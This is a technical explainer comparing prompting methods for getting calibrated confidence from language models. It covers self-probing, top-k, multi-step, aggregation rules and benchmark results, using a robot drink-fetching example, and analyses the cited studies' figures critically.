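Yin and colleagues also test a variant that they call self-probing-log. It replaces the written percentage with a yes-or-no reply, and the program reads how much probability the model assigns to each word. The two probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1:

confidence = P("yes") ÷ [P("yes") + P("no")]

Suppose that after "bring Coke to user" the model assigns a probability of 0.72 to "yes", 0.08 to "no" and the remaining 0.20 to other ways of starting the reply. The confidence is then 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08), or 0.90.

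The paper describes the calculation slightly differently, as a softmax over the probabilities of the two words. A softmax exponentiates each input and divides by the sum of the exponentials. With the logarithms of the probabilities as inputs, this gives exactly the formula above, and the "log" in the name suggests that the researchers did it this way. With the probabilities themselves as inputs, every confidence would fall between 0.27 and 0.73, and the Coke would get 0.65. This would affect calibration, but the plans would stay in almost the same order as long as "yes" and "no" take up nearly all the probability. The paper doesn't include the prompt for this variant, so it is also unclear exactly which question the "yes" answers.

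The variant comes from a test in which Kadavath and colleagues asked whether a proposed answer was true or false. They first tried it on answers written by people, taking one right and one wrong option from each multiple-choice question. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on these except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. Its own answers were harder to judge. Without worked examples in the prompt, the probability of "True" was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and did less to separate right answers from wrong ones.

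Tian and colleagues adapted the test for models that return only text. They asked the model the true-or-false question repeatedly and used the share of "True" replies as the confidence. This works without token probabilities, but it takes many calls, and the number of calls limits how many different confidence values are possible.

The probability a model assigns to "yes" is finer-grained than a written percentage, but it is less clear why it should equal the chance that the plan is right. If a model is 70% sure about the Coke and has to choose one word, "yes" is always the better choice. The probability of "yes" will match the 70% only if training rewarded the model for matching frequencies. Training to predict text does, because if 70% of similar statements in the training data are true and labelled as such, the best prediction for "True" is 70%. Training a chat model to give the replies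 people prefer does not reward this match. Kadavath and colleagues ran their main tests on models without chat training, while the robot planners were Llama models trained to follow instructions. The argument for expecting calibration is therefore weaker for the planners, although the probability of "yes" could still rank their plans well.

### What is the number about?

The vanilla and chain-of-thought robot prompts both ask how likely the action is to be "true", while the self-probing prompt doesn't define confidence. Xiong and colleagues used questions with one right answer, so a true answer was also correct and the one the questioner was looking for, but these meanings differ in the Coke example.

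Confidence could mean the probability that the action suits the request. The Coke is a drink, so it suits the request unless the person wants neither of the two drinks, perhaps because they avoid fizzy ones. If the model gives that a 5% chance, its confidence in the Coke should be 95%.

The number could also be the chance that the person meant the Coke. If the Coke and the Sprite are equally likely, each gets half of the 95%, or roughly 50%.

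The number could also cover the delivery. The arm in Ren and colleagues' kitchen had an 86% success rate, which would lower the 95% to 82%. The chance of delivering the drink the person had in mind would be half of that, 41%.

A model that writes 95% and one that writes 50% may therefore make the same predictions about the kitchen. We can't call either model overconfident or underconfident until we define the event its percentage refers to.

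Another problem with the delivery reading is that the prompt contains nothing about how reliable the arm is. The prompted planner has no equivalent of the value function in Ahn and colleagues' SayCan. Its confidence could reflect that opening a drawer is generally harder than picking up a can, but not that this gripper tends to drop cans.

In their own test, Kadavath and colleagues define a correct answer by "accepted truth in the wider world", and they distinguish this from whether the model knows the answer. An example they credit to Owain Evans shows that the two can differ. If a model is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks a number at random, it will be right about 75% of the time. But once it has picked 15, the probability that this answer is correct is 100%. Their definition works for questions about composite numbers and presidents, but not for which drink a stranger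 wants, because there is no accepted truth about that.

In a benchmark, the scoring rule determines the right confidence when an instruction fits more than one option. In the tasks of Ren and colleagues, which the robot comparison reuses, either a Coke or a Pepsi is correct for "Bring me a cola". For "Put the Coke in the drawer", the intended drawer is the top or the bottom one with equal probability, so the right confidence for either is 50%. The two instructions look alike in the prompt, because each fits two options and the prompt doesn't specify which scoring rule applies.

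This affects the ranking as well as the calibration. A test set might contain equal numbers of cola tasks, where 95% of plans succeed, and drawer tasks, where 50% do. A model that always rates suitability would give every plan 95%, and one that always rates intention would give every plan about 50%, so both would have an AUROC of 0.5. A third model with no more information about kitchens could happen to rate suitability for colas and intention for drawers. It would give them 95% and 50% and reach an AUROC of 0.78.

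One remedy is to name the event in the prompt, for example by asking how likely the person is to accept what the robot brings. The printed robot prompts don't do this. Another remedy is to include labelled examples in the prompt, as the "Certain/Uncertain" baseline of Ren and colleagues does. These could show the model what the label is supposed to track, but they have to be correct. In one of the printed examples, the instruction is to put a yellow box in front of "the cyan receptacle", meaning the blue bowl. The example response puts it in front of the blue block but is labelled "Certain".

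## Top-k and multi-step prompting: several numbers for one task

A vanilla reply of "bring Coke to user, 95%" doesn't show that there was also a Sprite on the counter. Top-k and multi-step prompting are both meant to reduce overconfidence by having the model write more than one number. In top-k prompting, the model also rates other actions the robot could take, while in multi-step prompting it rates each step of the reasoning behind one action. A program then has to turn these numbers into a single confidence before it can rank plans, and the rule it uses can matter as much as the prompt.

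### Top-k: several guesses in one reply

A top-k reply lists k guesses, each followed by the probability that it is correct, and includes no explanation. Tian and colleagues, who introduced the method, take the guess with the highest probability as the answer and use that probability as the confidence.

With k = 3, the model in the kitchen might give the Coke 50%, the Sprite 45% and the apple 5%. The robot still brings the Coke, but the recorded confidence is 50% instead of the vanilla reply's 95%. The two replies don't necessarily conflict. The Coke and the Sprite together get 95%, so the vanilla number may be the probability that the Coke is suitable, and the top-k number the probability that it is the item the person meant.

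Whether the lower number helps depends on the model's confidence for other instructions. If the person says "bring me the Coke", the top-k confidence might be 98%, while the vanilla confidence might be 95% again. Top-k prompting would then separate a clear instruction from an ambiguous one, which vanilla prompting did not. But a model might also lower its confidence in every plan by 20 points because it had to list alternatives. That could improve ECE without changing the ranking.

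Tian and colleagues motivate the prompt with psychology research, citing 1980s work by Lord and colleagues on "considering the opposite" and a later study by Mussweiler and colleagues (2000). The one-reply prompt only loosely follows the advice to think of alternatives first, because the model writes the Coke's probability straight after naming the Coke, before the Sprite has appeared in the text. The model may still take the Sprite into account, since the prompt asks for more guesses, but it doesn't have to. Tian and colleagues also tested a two-stage version, in which the model lists all its guesses first and assigns the probabilities in a second round. This is closer to the psychological advice but requires another call.

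The list is one piece of text that the model generates once. It is not a set of repeated samples, and it has nothing to do with top-k token sampling, a setting that restricts which tokens a model may choose from. The 45% for the Sprite doesn't mean that the model would choose the Sprite in 45 of 100 fresh attempts. It might choose the Coke every time. (KnowNo also lists several actions, but it uses token probabilities instead of written ones.)

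Researchers use very different values of k. Tian and colleagues tried one, two and four guesses, where one guess is essentially vanilla prompting. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) uses four on multiple-choice questions with four options, so the list covers every possible answer. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) uses ten. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) includes a version that combines top-k with chain-of-thought, in which the model reasons step by step before listing two guesses.

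For robot planning, a large k creates a problem that is rare with trivia. A model asked for ten guesses about a counter with three objects will run out of different plans and may list "bring Coke to user" and "pick up Coke" separately. If it splits Coke's 50% evenly between them, each gets 25% and Sprite becomes the top guess, even though the task is no more uncertain than before.

### Numbers that don't add up to 100%

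Xiong and colleagues describe awareness of several possible answers as a kind of normalisation, but their prompt doesn't require the probabilities to add up to 100%. A model that takes "correct" to mean "a suitable drink" could reasonably give 95% for the Coke, 95% for the Sprite and 5% for the apple, a total of 195%. A two-stage prompt printed in *PIE* (2025) even includes the statement that the probabilities for the guesses "are independent".

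An engineer can normalise the numbers by dividing each by the total:

normalised confidence = stated probability ÷ sum of all stated probabilities

Normalising turns the Coke's 95% into 95/195, or 49%. This makes sense if exactly one guess can be right and the list includes it. If either drink counts as success, the original 95% was sensible and 49% is far too low. Normalising also goes wrong when the list is incomplete. Suppose the model gives the Coke 40%, the Sprite 35% and the apple 5%, leaving 20% for anything unlisted, such as the person wanting water. Normalising raises the Coke to 50% and leaves no probability for unlisted answers.

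Normalising can change how plans rank, unlike the rescaling that can repair ECE, because the new number depends on the whole list. For example, two plans that both have a top probability of 60% are tied before normalising. If the second guess has 60% in one list and 20% in the other, and the third guess has 0% in both, the normalised values are 50% and 75%.

In *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024) asked models for a probability for every label in text-classification tasks and found that some models gave probabilities that did not sum to 1. They also warn against putting the stated probabilities into a softmax without first taking their logarithms. Skipping that step would flatten the probabilities, as it would the "yes" probabilities in self-probing-log.

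Another solution is to ask for a proper distribution from the start. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) compares ordinary top-k, with two guesses, to a prompt that requires the probabilities to sum to 1 and, for open-ended questions, includes "None of the above" in the list. In the kitchen example, the 20% for the water would go to "None of the above".

### Adding repeated samples

Top-k can be combined with repeated sampling, which means sending the same prompt several times and comparing the replies. Xiong and colleagues sample five replies at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how random the output is. They also try rewording the question and adding misleading hints, on the theory that an uncertain model is easier to sway.

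The simplest way to combine the replies is consistency, the share that agree with the chosen answer. Avg-Conf weights each reply by its stated confidence:

Avg-Conf = sum of the confidences of replies that agree with the answer ÷ sum of the confidences of all replies

As written, the formula uses one answer and one number from each reply. Suppose three replies put the Coke first, at 50% each, and two put the Sprite first, at 60% each. Consistency for the Coke is 3/5, or 60%. Avg-Conf is lower, at 150/(150 + 120), or 56%, because the confidence numbers for the Sprite were higher.

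Despite its name, Avg-Conf isn't an average of the confidences. If all five replies put the Coke first at 50%, it gives 250/250, or 100%, which hides the doubt that the list was supposed to bring out. Dividing by the number of replies instead would have kept the 50%. Xiong and colleagues describe plain top-k as Avg-Conf with one reply, but their formula would then give 100% for every question. They must have used the stated number directly, because the AUROCs they report for single-reply top-k differ from the 0.5 that a constant would get.

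Pair-Rank ignores the stated percentages and uses only the order of the guesses, on the assumption that a model may be better at ranking two answers than at putting numbers on them. It looks for one probability P for each distinct answer, with all of them summing to 1, that best explains the orders in the replies. For two answers u and v, it assumes that

P(u is listed above v) = P(u) ÷ [P(u) + P(v)]

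and it chooses the P's that minimise

− Σ log { P(u) ÷ [P(u) + P(v)] }

where the sum runs over every reply and every pair in which u is listed above v. In the example, if the apple always comes last, the Coke is above the Sprite in three replies out of five. The best fit is 60% for the Coke, 40% for the Sprite and practically nothing for the apple.

Here Pair-Rank agrees with consistency, but it also uses the lower ranks. Suppose half the replies rank Coke first, Sprite second and water third, and the other half reverse that order. Sprite never comes first, so its consistency is zero. Pair-Rank gives each drink a score of one third because every pair is tied.

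The formula for pairs follows if the model draws its guesses at random without replacement, with each answer's chance of being drawn proportional to its probability. Removing other answers doesn't change the ratio between the chances of u and v. But the prompt asks for guesses in order of likelihood. A model that followed it perfectly would list the Coke above the Sprite every time, whether it put them at 50% and 45% or at 90% and 5%, and Pair-Rank would push the Coke towards 100% in both cases. The method can detect that two answers have similar probabilities only if their order varies between samples.

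Xiong and colleagues nevertheless recommend top-k with repeated sampling as their general-purpose method, with Pair-Rank when the exact probability matters and Avg-Conf for spotting failures.

### Multi-step: a confidence for every step

In the multi-step prompt, the model breaks the problem down into steps, gives its confidence that each step is correct, and ends with an answer and an overall confidence. Xiong and colleagues hoped that rating the steps would help the model find the weak point in its reasoning. To get one number, they multiply the step confidences:

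C = C₁ × C₂ × … × Cₙ

For the request for a drink, the model might write five steps:

1. The person wants a drink (95%).
2. The Coke and the Sprite are drinks (100%).
3. The Coke is the one they want (50%).
4. The Coke is within reach (95%).
5. The robot should bring it to the user (95%).

The product is 43%. The method identifies the weak point, the choice between the drinks, only because the explanation included that choice as a step. If the explanation had not mentioned the Sprite, the product would have been high.

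Multiplying step confidences also gives longer plans lower scores. Five steps at 95% give 0.95⁵, or 77%, and ten give 60%. A model that writes 95% for every step therefore ranks plans from shortest to longest. This can produce an AUROC above 0.5 if long tasks fail more often, but counting the steps would give the same ranking.

There is less reason to expect the number of steps to be informative in the robot tasks of Yin and colleagues, where the steps are steps of reasoning and the answer can be a single action, such as bringing the Coke. Ten steps instead of five may just mean that the model explained the same decision in more detail. To keep the product at 77%, it would have to raise each confidence from 95% to about 97.5%. Models that mostly write multiples of five can't do that, because their only options are 95% and 100%.

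### What multiplication assumes

The probability that every step is right is always a product, but of a particular kind:

P(all steps right) = P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right, given that step 1 is) × …

Multiplying the numbers is correct if each one is the chance that a step is right given that all the earlier steps are. If each is instead the overall chance that the step is right, multiplying is correct only if the steps succeed or fail independently. The prompt's wording, confidence "that this step is correct", could mean either.

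Multiplying the confidences for each step assumes that the steps fail independently, which is badly wrong when one misreading can ruin them all. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of having misunderstood the instruction, in which case all five steps are wrong, and otherwise all five are right. Each step has a 95% chance of being right, and so does the whole plan. Multiplying the five step probabilities gives only 77%, because it counts the same 5% risk five times.

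Errors can also be linked in the opposite way. Suppose a plan has two steps, each right half the time, and exactly one of them is wrong on every run. Confidences of 50% for each step would be perfectly calibrated and their product would be 25%, but the plan would never work. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) proves that calibrated steps do not guarantee a calibrated confidence for the whole run. It also reports linked errors across steps in real agent runs.

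Taking the product also means treating a plan as wrong if any step is wrong, even though a later step can correct an earlier one. If the model first reasons that the apple counts as a drink and then corrects itself, the final action can still be good, but low confidence in the abandoned step lowers the product.

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) uses multiplication in a setting that suits it better, because the whole claim is false if any part is false. One model breaks the claim that an agent completed its task into smaller claims that together define success. Another model rates the smallest claims against evidence from the agent's run, and the confidence in each larger claim is the product of the confidences in the claims below it. Multiplication still assumes that the parts are independent, but their errors can share a cause.

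For software agents, it is also unclear what counts as a "correct step". Hathidara points out that long tasks often have many valid routes, so several actions may be acceptable at the same point, and instead asks at each step for the probability that the whole task will succeed. These probabilities should never be multiplied. Five successive estimates of 80% mean that the chance of success has stayed at 80%, but their product is 33%. *Last Step Matters* (2026) defines confidence differently, as confidence that a step will yield valuable and relevant information.

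### Product, minimum, mean or last value

The drink plan above has step confidences of 95%, 100%, 50%, 95% and 95%. A longer plan, by comparison, might have ten steps, all at 90%.

| Rule | Drink plan | Ten-step plan | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 43% | 35% | drink plan |
| Minimum | 50% | 90% | ten-step plan |
| Mean | 87% | 90% | ten-step plan |
| Last value | 95% | 90% | drink plan |

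Taking the minimum scores a plan by its weakest step and doesn't penalise length as such. If the step confidences are calibrated, the minimum is also the highest possible chance that all the steps are right, reached when the other steps fail only if the weakest one does too. The lowest possible chance is 100% minus the sum of the steps' chances of error, or 0% if that sum exceeds 100%. For the drink plan, the chances of error are 5%, 0%, 50%, 5% and 5%, which total 65%, so the chance that every step is right lies between 35% and 50%. For the ten-step plan, it lies between 0% and 90%. Even perfectly calibrated step confidences can therefore leave a long plan's chance of being right almost unknown unless we know how the errors are linked.

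The mean is the expected share of steps that are right, which is not what the operator wants to know. Obvious steps raise it, so five more steps at 100% would lift the drink plan's mean from 87% to 93.5% without making the person any more likely to want the Coke. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) includes a rule called a product that is actually a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n confidences. This removes the automatic penalty for length, but the rule gives 84% for the drink plan and 90% for the longer plan, so it behaves much more like the mean than like the product.

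The model writes the last value with all the earlier steps in view, so this value could reflect them all. In the drink plan, though, the last step is easy, and its 95% doesn't account for the coin toss in step 3.

None of these rules is right for every plan. Multiplying the confidences suits a plan that must avoid several separate hazards, while taking the minimum suits one where a single source of doubt affects the whole plan. The model's reply doesn't show which case applies.

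### What the robot comparison leaves open

Yin and colleagues' multi-step prompt asks for a confidence in each step and an overall confidence, but their paper doesn't report which they scored. They describe the method as extracting a confidence for each step, and their discussion of the results mentions "stepwise confidence aggregation". This suggests that they combined the step values, probably by multiplying them as Xiong and colleagues did, but they give no formula. If they scored the overall confidence, the method is a variant of chain-of-thought prompting, because the model gives that confidence after written reasoning and an answer. If they scored the product, the length penalty applies.

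The paper doesn't report the value of k for top-k or the number of steps for multi-step either. The printed prompts have the letters "k" and "K" where the numbers would go. If the researchers sent them in that form, the number of guesses or steps was up to the model and may have varied from task to task. Xiong and colleagues don't report either value.

The robot prompts also differ in ways unrelated to confidence. Four of the five require the action to use one of five verbs, but the multi-step prompt does not. A multi-step planner might therefore propose a different action from a vanilla planner, not just a different confidence number.

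### What each method costs

| Method | Model calls | Output for one plan |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 1 | an action and a number |
| Chain-of-thought | 1 | an explanation, an action and a number |
| Self-probing | 2 | an action, then a number, with brief reasoning in the original version |
| Top-k | 1 | k actions and k numbers |
| Multi-step | 1 | n steps of reasoning with a number each, then an action and an overall number |
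| Top-k with five samples | 5 | 5k actions and 5k numbers |

Models generate text one token at a time, so longer replies take longer and usually cost more. Top-k replies are short. *Instinct vs. Reflection* limits the reply for four guesses to eight very short lines, which is less text than most step-by-step explanations. Multi-step prompting usually needs the longest single reply. Self-probing can produce very little text, but the program has to send the scene and the instruction twice and wait for the first reply before requesting the second. Xiong and colleagues cite the extra call as a reason to prefer top-k.

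The differences in the number of calls grow when an agent needs a confidence for every action. Over ten actions, a vanilla or top-k prompt takes ten calls, self-probing takes twenty, and top-k with five samples takes fifty. Matsnev considers repeated sampling too slow and expensive for most interactive agents, and tests only methods that produce the action and its confidence in a single pass.

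## Comparisons on questions with known answers

Most of the evidence about the five prompts comes from question-answering benchmarks. Xiong and colleagues made the original comparison in 2023, using models that have long since been replaced (GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA 2 70B and Vicuna 13B). They tested all five models with the vanilla prompt on eight question sets covering commonsense, arithmetic, symbolic puzzles (working out dates, counting objects), professional law and business ethics. They compared the prompts only on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using five of the sets, one from each subject.

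The paper multiplies its scores by 100, so an AUROC of 50 is chance. These are the vanilla averages:

| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
| Vicuna 13B | 46.1 | 52.5 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 43.6 | 56.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.7 | 55.1 |
| GPT-4 | 18.0 | 62.7 |

GPT-4 was clearly the best, but its average AUROC of 62.7 corresponds to an SR-HR-AUC of only about 0.25. That average also depends a good deal on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, where GPT-4 reached 81.0. Its average without GSM8K is 60.1, and it reached 52.0 on counting objects.

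The models usually gave confidences of 80% to 100%, whether their answers were right or wrong. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating how people express confidence. When confidence hardly varies, ECE is roughly that confidence minus the accuracy. A model can then lower its ECE just by getting more questions right, which may explain much of the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

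### Chain-of-thought raised the accuracy, not the doubt

For GPT-3.5, the paper gives results with the vanilla prompt and with chain-of-thought:

| Question set | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school arithmetic | 28 → 80.3 | 66 → 10 | 65 → 55 |
| Dates | 47 → 73.2 | 48 → 23 | 65 → 57 |
| Commonsense (StrategyQA) | 65.8 → 67.9 | 26 → 22 | 53 → 60 |
| Professional law | 45.5 → 51.7 | 44 → 37 | 50 → 49 |
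| Business ethics | 67 → 61 | 23 → 30 | 55 → 56 |

On arithmetic, ECE fell from 66 to 10 with reasoning because accuracy rose by 52 points while the model's stated confidence stayed roughly the same. The sum of ECE and accuracy is the highest average confidence the model can have had, and it equals the average if the model was overconfident at every confidence level. For arithmetic, this sum is 94% without reasoning and 90% with it. On the other four sets, it changes by less than two points.

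Business ethics shows the same thing in reverse. Reasoning lowered accuracy by 6 points there, and ECE went up by 7.

Xiong and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the distribution of the confidences, which stayed between 80% and 100%. The ranking got slightly worse on average. On arithmetic, AUROC fell from 65 to 55, but the answers had also changed, so the fall doesn't show that reasoning made the model worse at judging the same answers. Most of the vanilla model's mistakes were gone, and the ones that remained may have been harder to spot.

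Small differences between these figures deserve little weight because the paper reports some of them inconsistently. Another table lists GPT-3.5's vanilla AUROC on dates as 57 instead of 65. If 57 is correct, chain-of-thought made no difference there. The paper also gives both 49 and 52.2 for chain-of-thought on law.

### Multi-step and top-k changed the numbers themselves

The paper compares multi-step prompting with chain-of-thought, because both involve written reasoning. Averaging its GPT-3.5 results over the same five sets puts all four prompts side by side:

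| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Highest possible average confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 50.7 | 41.4 | 57.6 | 92 |
| Chain-of-thought | 66.8 | 24.4 | 55.4 | 91 |
| Multi-step | 63.9 | 23.8 | 60.0 | 88 |
| Top-k | 45.3 | 17.8 | 65.2 | 63 |

Multi-step prompting had about the same ECE as chain-of-thought and a somewhat higher AUROC. Most of that gain came from the date questions, where AUROC rose from 57 to 72 while accuracy fell by almost 10 points. On arithmetic, ECE worsened from 10 to 22. ECE doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low, so the average confidence on arithmetic could have been anywhere from 54% to 98%. Multiplying the confidences for several steps may well have made it too low.

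Top-k had the best ECE and AUROC but the worst accuracy. Xiong and colleagues attribute the lower ECE of chain-of-thought, multi-step and top-k largely to better accuracy. That can't explain the result for top-k, because its accuracy was lower than vanilla prompting's on four of the five sets and the same on the fifth. GPT-3.5 must have stated much lower confidence when it had to list several guesses, averaging at most 63%.

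The lower confidence scores also separated right answers from wrong ones better, except on arithmetic. AUROC rose from 55 to 73 on business ethics and by 8 or 9 points on law, commonsense and dates. On arithmetic it fell from 65 to 58.5, and the model got only 23% of the problems right, compared with 80% when it reasoned first.

The paper's figures for top-k also conflict. A second table gives an ECE of 39.8 on arithmetic instead of 19.6, and 40.1 on dates instead of 26.1. With those values, the average ECE is 24.6, about the same as for chain-of-thought. Average AUROC is 65.9 in that table, so top-k's advantage in ranking correct answers above incorrect ones is better supported than its advantage in calibration.

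### GPT-4 and the lack of a winner

Xiong and colleagues show their GPT-4 results and all their self-probing results as bar charts. They found that self-probing improved on vanilla prompting most consistently on GPT-4, while top-k did best on GPT-3.5, judging by average rank and improvement across the five kinds of question. No prompt was best on every question set and both models. The gains were smaller on GPT-4, which was less overconfident to begin with.

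On GPT-4, top-k did about as well as self-probing with half the calls. Telling the model what attitude to take made little difference. ECE was 28 when the prompt began with "You are a cautious GPT" and 27 when it began with "You are a confident GPT", while AUROC was less than three points higher with the cautious prompt.

### Repeated samples and token probabilities

Confidence can also be estimated from the consistency of a model's replies, rather than from a number the model states. Xiong and colleagues measured consistency over five chain-of-thought replies from GPT-3.5 and found an average AUROC of 73.0, compared with 56.4 for the confidence stated in a single chain-of-thought reply and 65.2 for that in a single top-k reply.

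Consistency's lead over top-k comes mostly from arithmetic, where it scored 92.7 and top-k scored 58.5. On the other four sets, consistency averaged 68.1 and top-k 66.9, a small gain for five calls instead of one. Agreement between answers is probably most useful in arithmetic because a slip in a calculation can lead to many different wrong numbers, while a model with a false belief about the law can repeat it every time.

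Weighting the five replies by their stated confidences, a rule called Avg-Conf, still raised average AUROC from 73.0 to 74.5 and lowered ECE from 18.7 to 14.8. But on GPT-4 with top-k prompts, Avg-Conf, consistency and Pair-Rank all had an average AUROC of about 67. Avg-Conf had the highest AUROC on five of the six question sets there, but scored 41.0 on arithmetic, which is worse than chance. This is a reason to be cautious about the paper's advice to use Avg-Conf for spotting failures.

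Token probabilities also did better than stated confidence in most cases. Xiong and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 because they could read its token probabilities. With top-k prompts, its stated confidence had an average AUROC of 54.2, where 50 is chance, and the probability of the answer's tokens had 62.5. With chain-of-thought, stated confidence was close to 50 on all five datasets, so it contained practically no information about whether an answer was correct. They call the overall gap, "0.522 to 0.605 in AUROC", narrow, but the higher figure is almost five times as far above chance (0.5 on this scale) as the lower one.

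### Listing guesses on factual questions

Tian and colleagues tested factual recall: 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science exam questions and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. Their models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. The scores from here on run from 0 to 1, so an ECE of 0.234 corresponds to 23.4 above. (Their definition of ECE mentions a "(squared)" error, so its absolute levels may not be comparable with those of the other study.)

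On the science questions, GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 0.234 with one guess, 0.132 with two and 0.065 with four. ECE also fell with each increase in guesses for the other four models. On trivia, the models were already much better calibrated and had little room to improve, and four guesses made GPT-4 and Claude 1 slightly worse. We'd expect this if listing alternatives mainly makes models state lower confidence, which helps when they are overconfident.

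Ranking barely changed. For GPT-3.5 on science questions, Tian and colleagues report an AUC of 0.744 with one guess and 0.763 with four. This AUC is the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, where coverage is the share of questions the model answers, starting with those it is most confident about. If the confidences are random, the AUC equals the model's accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time would then get an AUC of about 0.90 but an AUROC of 0.5. The AUC of 0.763 therefore can't be compared with Xiong and colleagues' AUROC of 65.2 for top-k, and a change in AUC can come from better answers as well as better ranking.

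Much of the benefit of listing several guesses also disappears if the operator can rescale the confidence numbers. After Tian and colleagues fitted a single correction parameter on part of the data, the gap in GPT-3.5's ECE on science questions shrank from 17 points to about 3 (0.084 with one guess and 0.051 with four).

They also asked GPT-3.5 for the probability in a second round of the same dialogue, instead of together with the answer. When the model gave one guess, this raised its ECE on all three sets (from 0.234 to 0.340 on science) and lowered its AUC on all three. The original self-probing method differs in that it uses a new chat and lets the model reason about the answer, but these results show that asking a second question does not in itself improve the confidence estimates.

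Stated confidence did better relative to repeated sampling here than in the other study. On science questions, agreement among ten sampled answers gave GPT-3.5 an ECE of 0.256 and an AUC of 0.752, close to the 0.234 and 0.744 from a single stated confidence. The sampled answers contained no written reasoning, and the questions tested knowledge, not calculation.

### Do the two studies disagree about chain-of-thought?

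Tian and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting does not improve the calibration of stated confidence, but Xiong and colleagues list it among the prompts that reduce overconfidence. Both tested GPT-3.5 in 2023, so their findings seem to contradict each other.

The measured effect of chain-of-thought depends partly on the baseline. In the main chain-of-thought test by Tian and colleagues, the model reasons and answers first, then gives the probability in a second round. Its ECE on the science questions was 0.323, much worse than the 0.234 for a guess and a probability in one reply. But that comparison changes the number of rounds as well as the reasoning. With two rounds and no reasoning, ECE was 0.340. Compared with that baseline, chain-of-thought lowered ECE by about 0.01 to 0.02 on each of the three question sets, which is close to no effect.

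The rest of the difference comes from the types of questions. In Xiong and colleagues' results, ECE improved by about as much as accuracy did. On arithmetic, accuracy rose 52 points and ECE fell 56, while on commonsense questions accuracy rose 2 points and ECE fell 4. Working step by step helps a model calculate, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. If reasoning barely changed accuracy on science and trivia questions, it should have barely changed ECE too. Tian and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to problems that need a lot of reasoning.

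The two studies are therefore compatible. Neither found that chain-of-thought made a model noticeably better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Which findings held on newer models

Later papers often reuse the 2023 material without repeating the comparison. *SteerConf* (2025), for example, uses seven of the eight question sets, with chain-of-thought confidence as the baseline for its own method. The prompt names have also changed meaning. The "vanilla" prompt in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) asks the model to rate a proposed answer, which is closer to self-probing.

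*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a rerun. It compares vanilla prompting, a two-step "self-reflection" method that resembles self-probing, top-k with three guesses, and top-k combined with self-reflection. Five models answered SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that most models get wrong.

Their score, BAS, stands for a user who acts on an answer only if the confidence is above some threshold t. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one costs t/(1 − t), so a user with a threshold of 90% loses 9 for each mistake. Averaged over all thresholds, an answer with confidence s scores

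s if it is right, and s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong.

A right answer given with 95% confidence earns 0.95, and a wrong one loses 2.05. A model that always states 0% confidence, and so never acts, scores 0.

| Model | Vanilla | Self-reflection | Top-3 | Top-3 with self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −3.86 | −0.94 | −0.42 | −0.91 |
| GPT-oss-120B | −0.66 | −0.61 | −0.22 | −0.31 |
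| Grok-3 Mini | −0.86 | −0.92 | −0.50 | −0.58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.97 | −2.05 | −0.25 | −0.54 |
| Phi-4 | −3.63 | −3.60 | −0.61 | −2.23 |

Top-k was best on all five models. Self-reflection helped GPT-4o-mini a great deal, barely changed Phi-4's results, and made top-k worse every time. The steady gain from self-probing on GPT-4 in 2023 did not recur across these models.

Top-k again improved calibration, but Wu and colleagues found that accuracy and their ranking measure stayed largely the same across the prompts. Every top-k score was still below 0, so a user who acted on these numbers would have done better by never acting.

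Rescaling raised scores more than any prompt did. Wu and colleagues fitted a correction to the vanilla confidences on 1,000 separate questions, and the five models' scores rose to between 0.00 and 0.03. For GPT-oss-120B, fitting on 50 questions worked nearly as well, lowering ECE from 64% to about 6%. But a score near 0 is hardly better than never acting. Llama 3.3 was right 19% of the time, so it would have scored 0.19 if it had given its right answers 100% confidence and its wrong ones 0%, but it scored only 0.02 after rescaling. The correction removed the overconfidence, but the rescaled confidences contained little information about which answers were right.

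### The Amazon study: small gains and few values

Merdjanovska and colleagues also found that top-k slightly improved ranking. They had Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet label film reviews, questions and shopping results, with the models' built-in reasoning off and then on. Asking for two guesses instead of one raised average AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03 for both models, with reasoning on or off, and lowered ECE by 0.03 to 0.05.

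Reasoning itself made little difference to the ranking. With the vanilla prompt, Qwen's AUROC was 0.661 without reasoning and 0.659 with it, and Claude's rose from 0.691 to 0.707. This agrees with both 2023 studies.

Consistency did badly, the opposite of Xiong and colleagues' result. With reasoning off, its AUROC was 0.573 on Qwen and 0.579 on Claude, the lowest of any real method in the comparison. Four samples give only a coarse confidence score, and a model choosing from a short list of labels can easily make the same mistake four times. Repeated sampling seems to work well for arithmetic but not for every task.

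The stated numbers also still cluster on a few values. On each of the four datasets, Qwen used between 8 and 12 distinct values, and the five most common made up 92% of its answers on average. For Claude the figure was 96%. Reasoning made little difference, and neither did using a scale from 0 to 9, where Qwen mostly answered 8 or 9.

Merdjanovska and colleagues propose a remedy for models whose token probabilities are available. Instead of taking the written "95%" at face value, a program averages over the digits the model might have written:

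confidence = 10 × (average first digit) + (average second digit)

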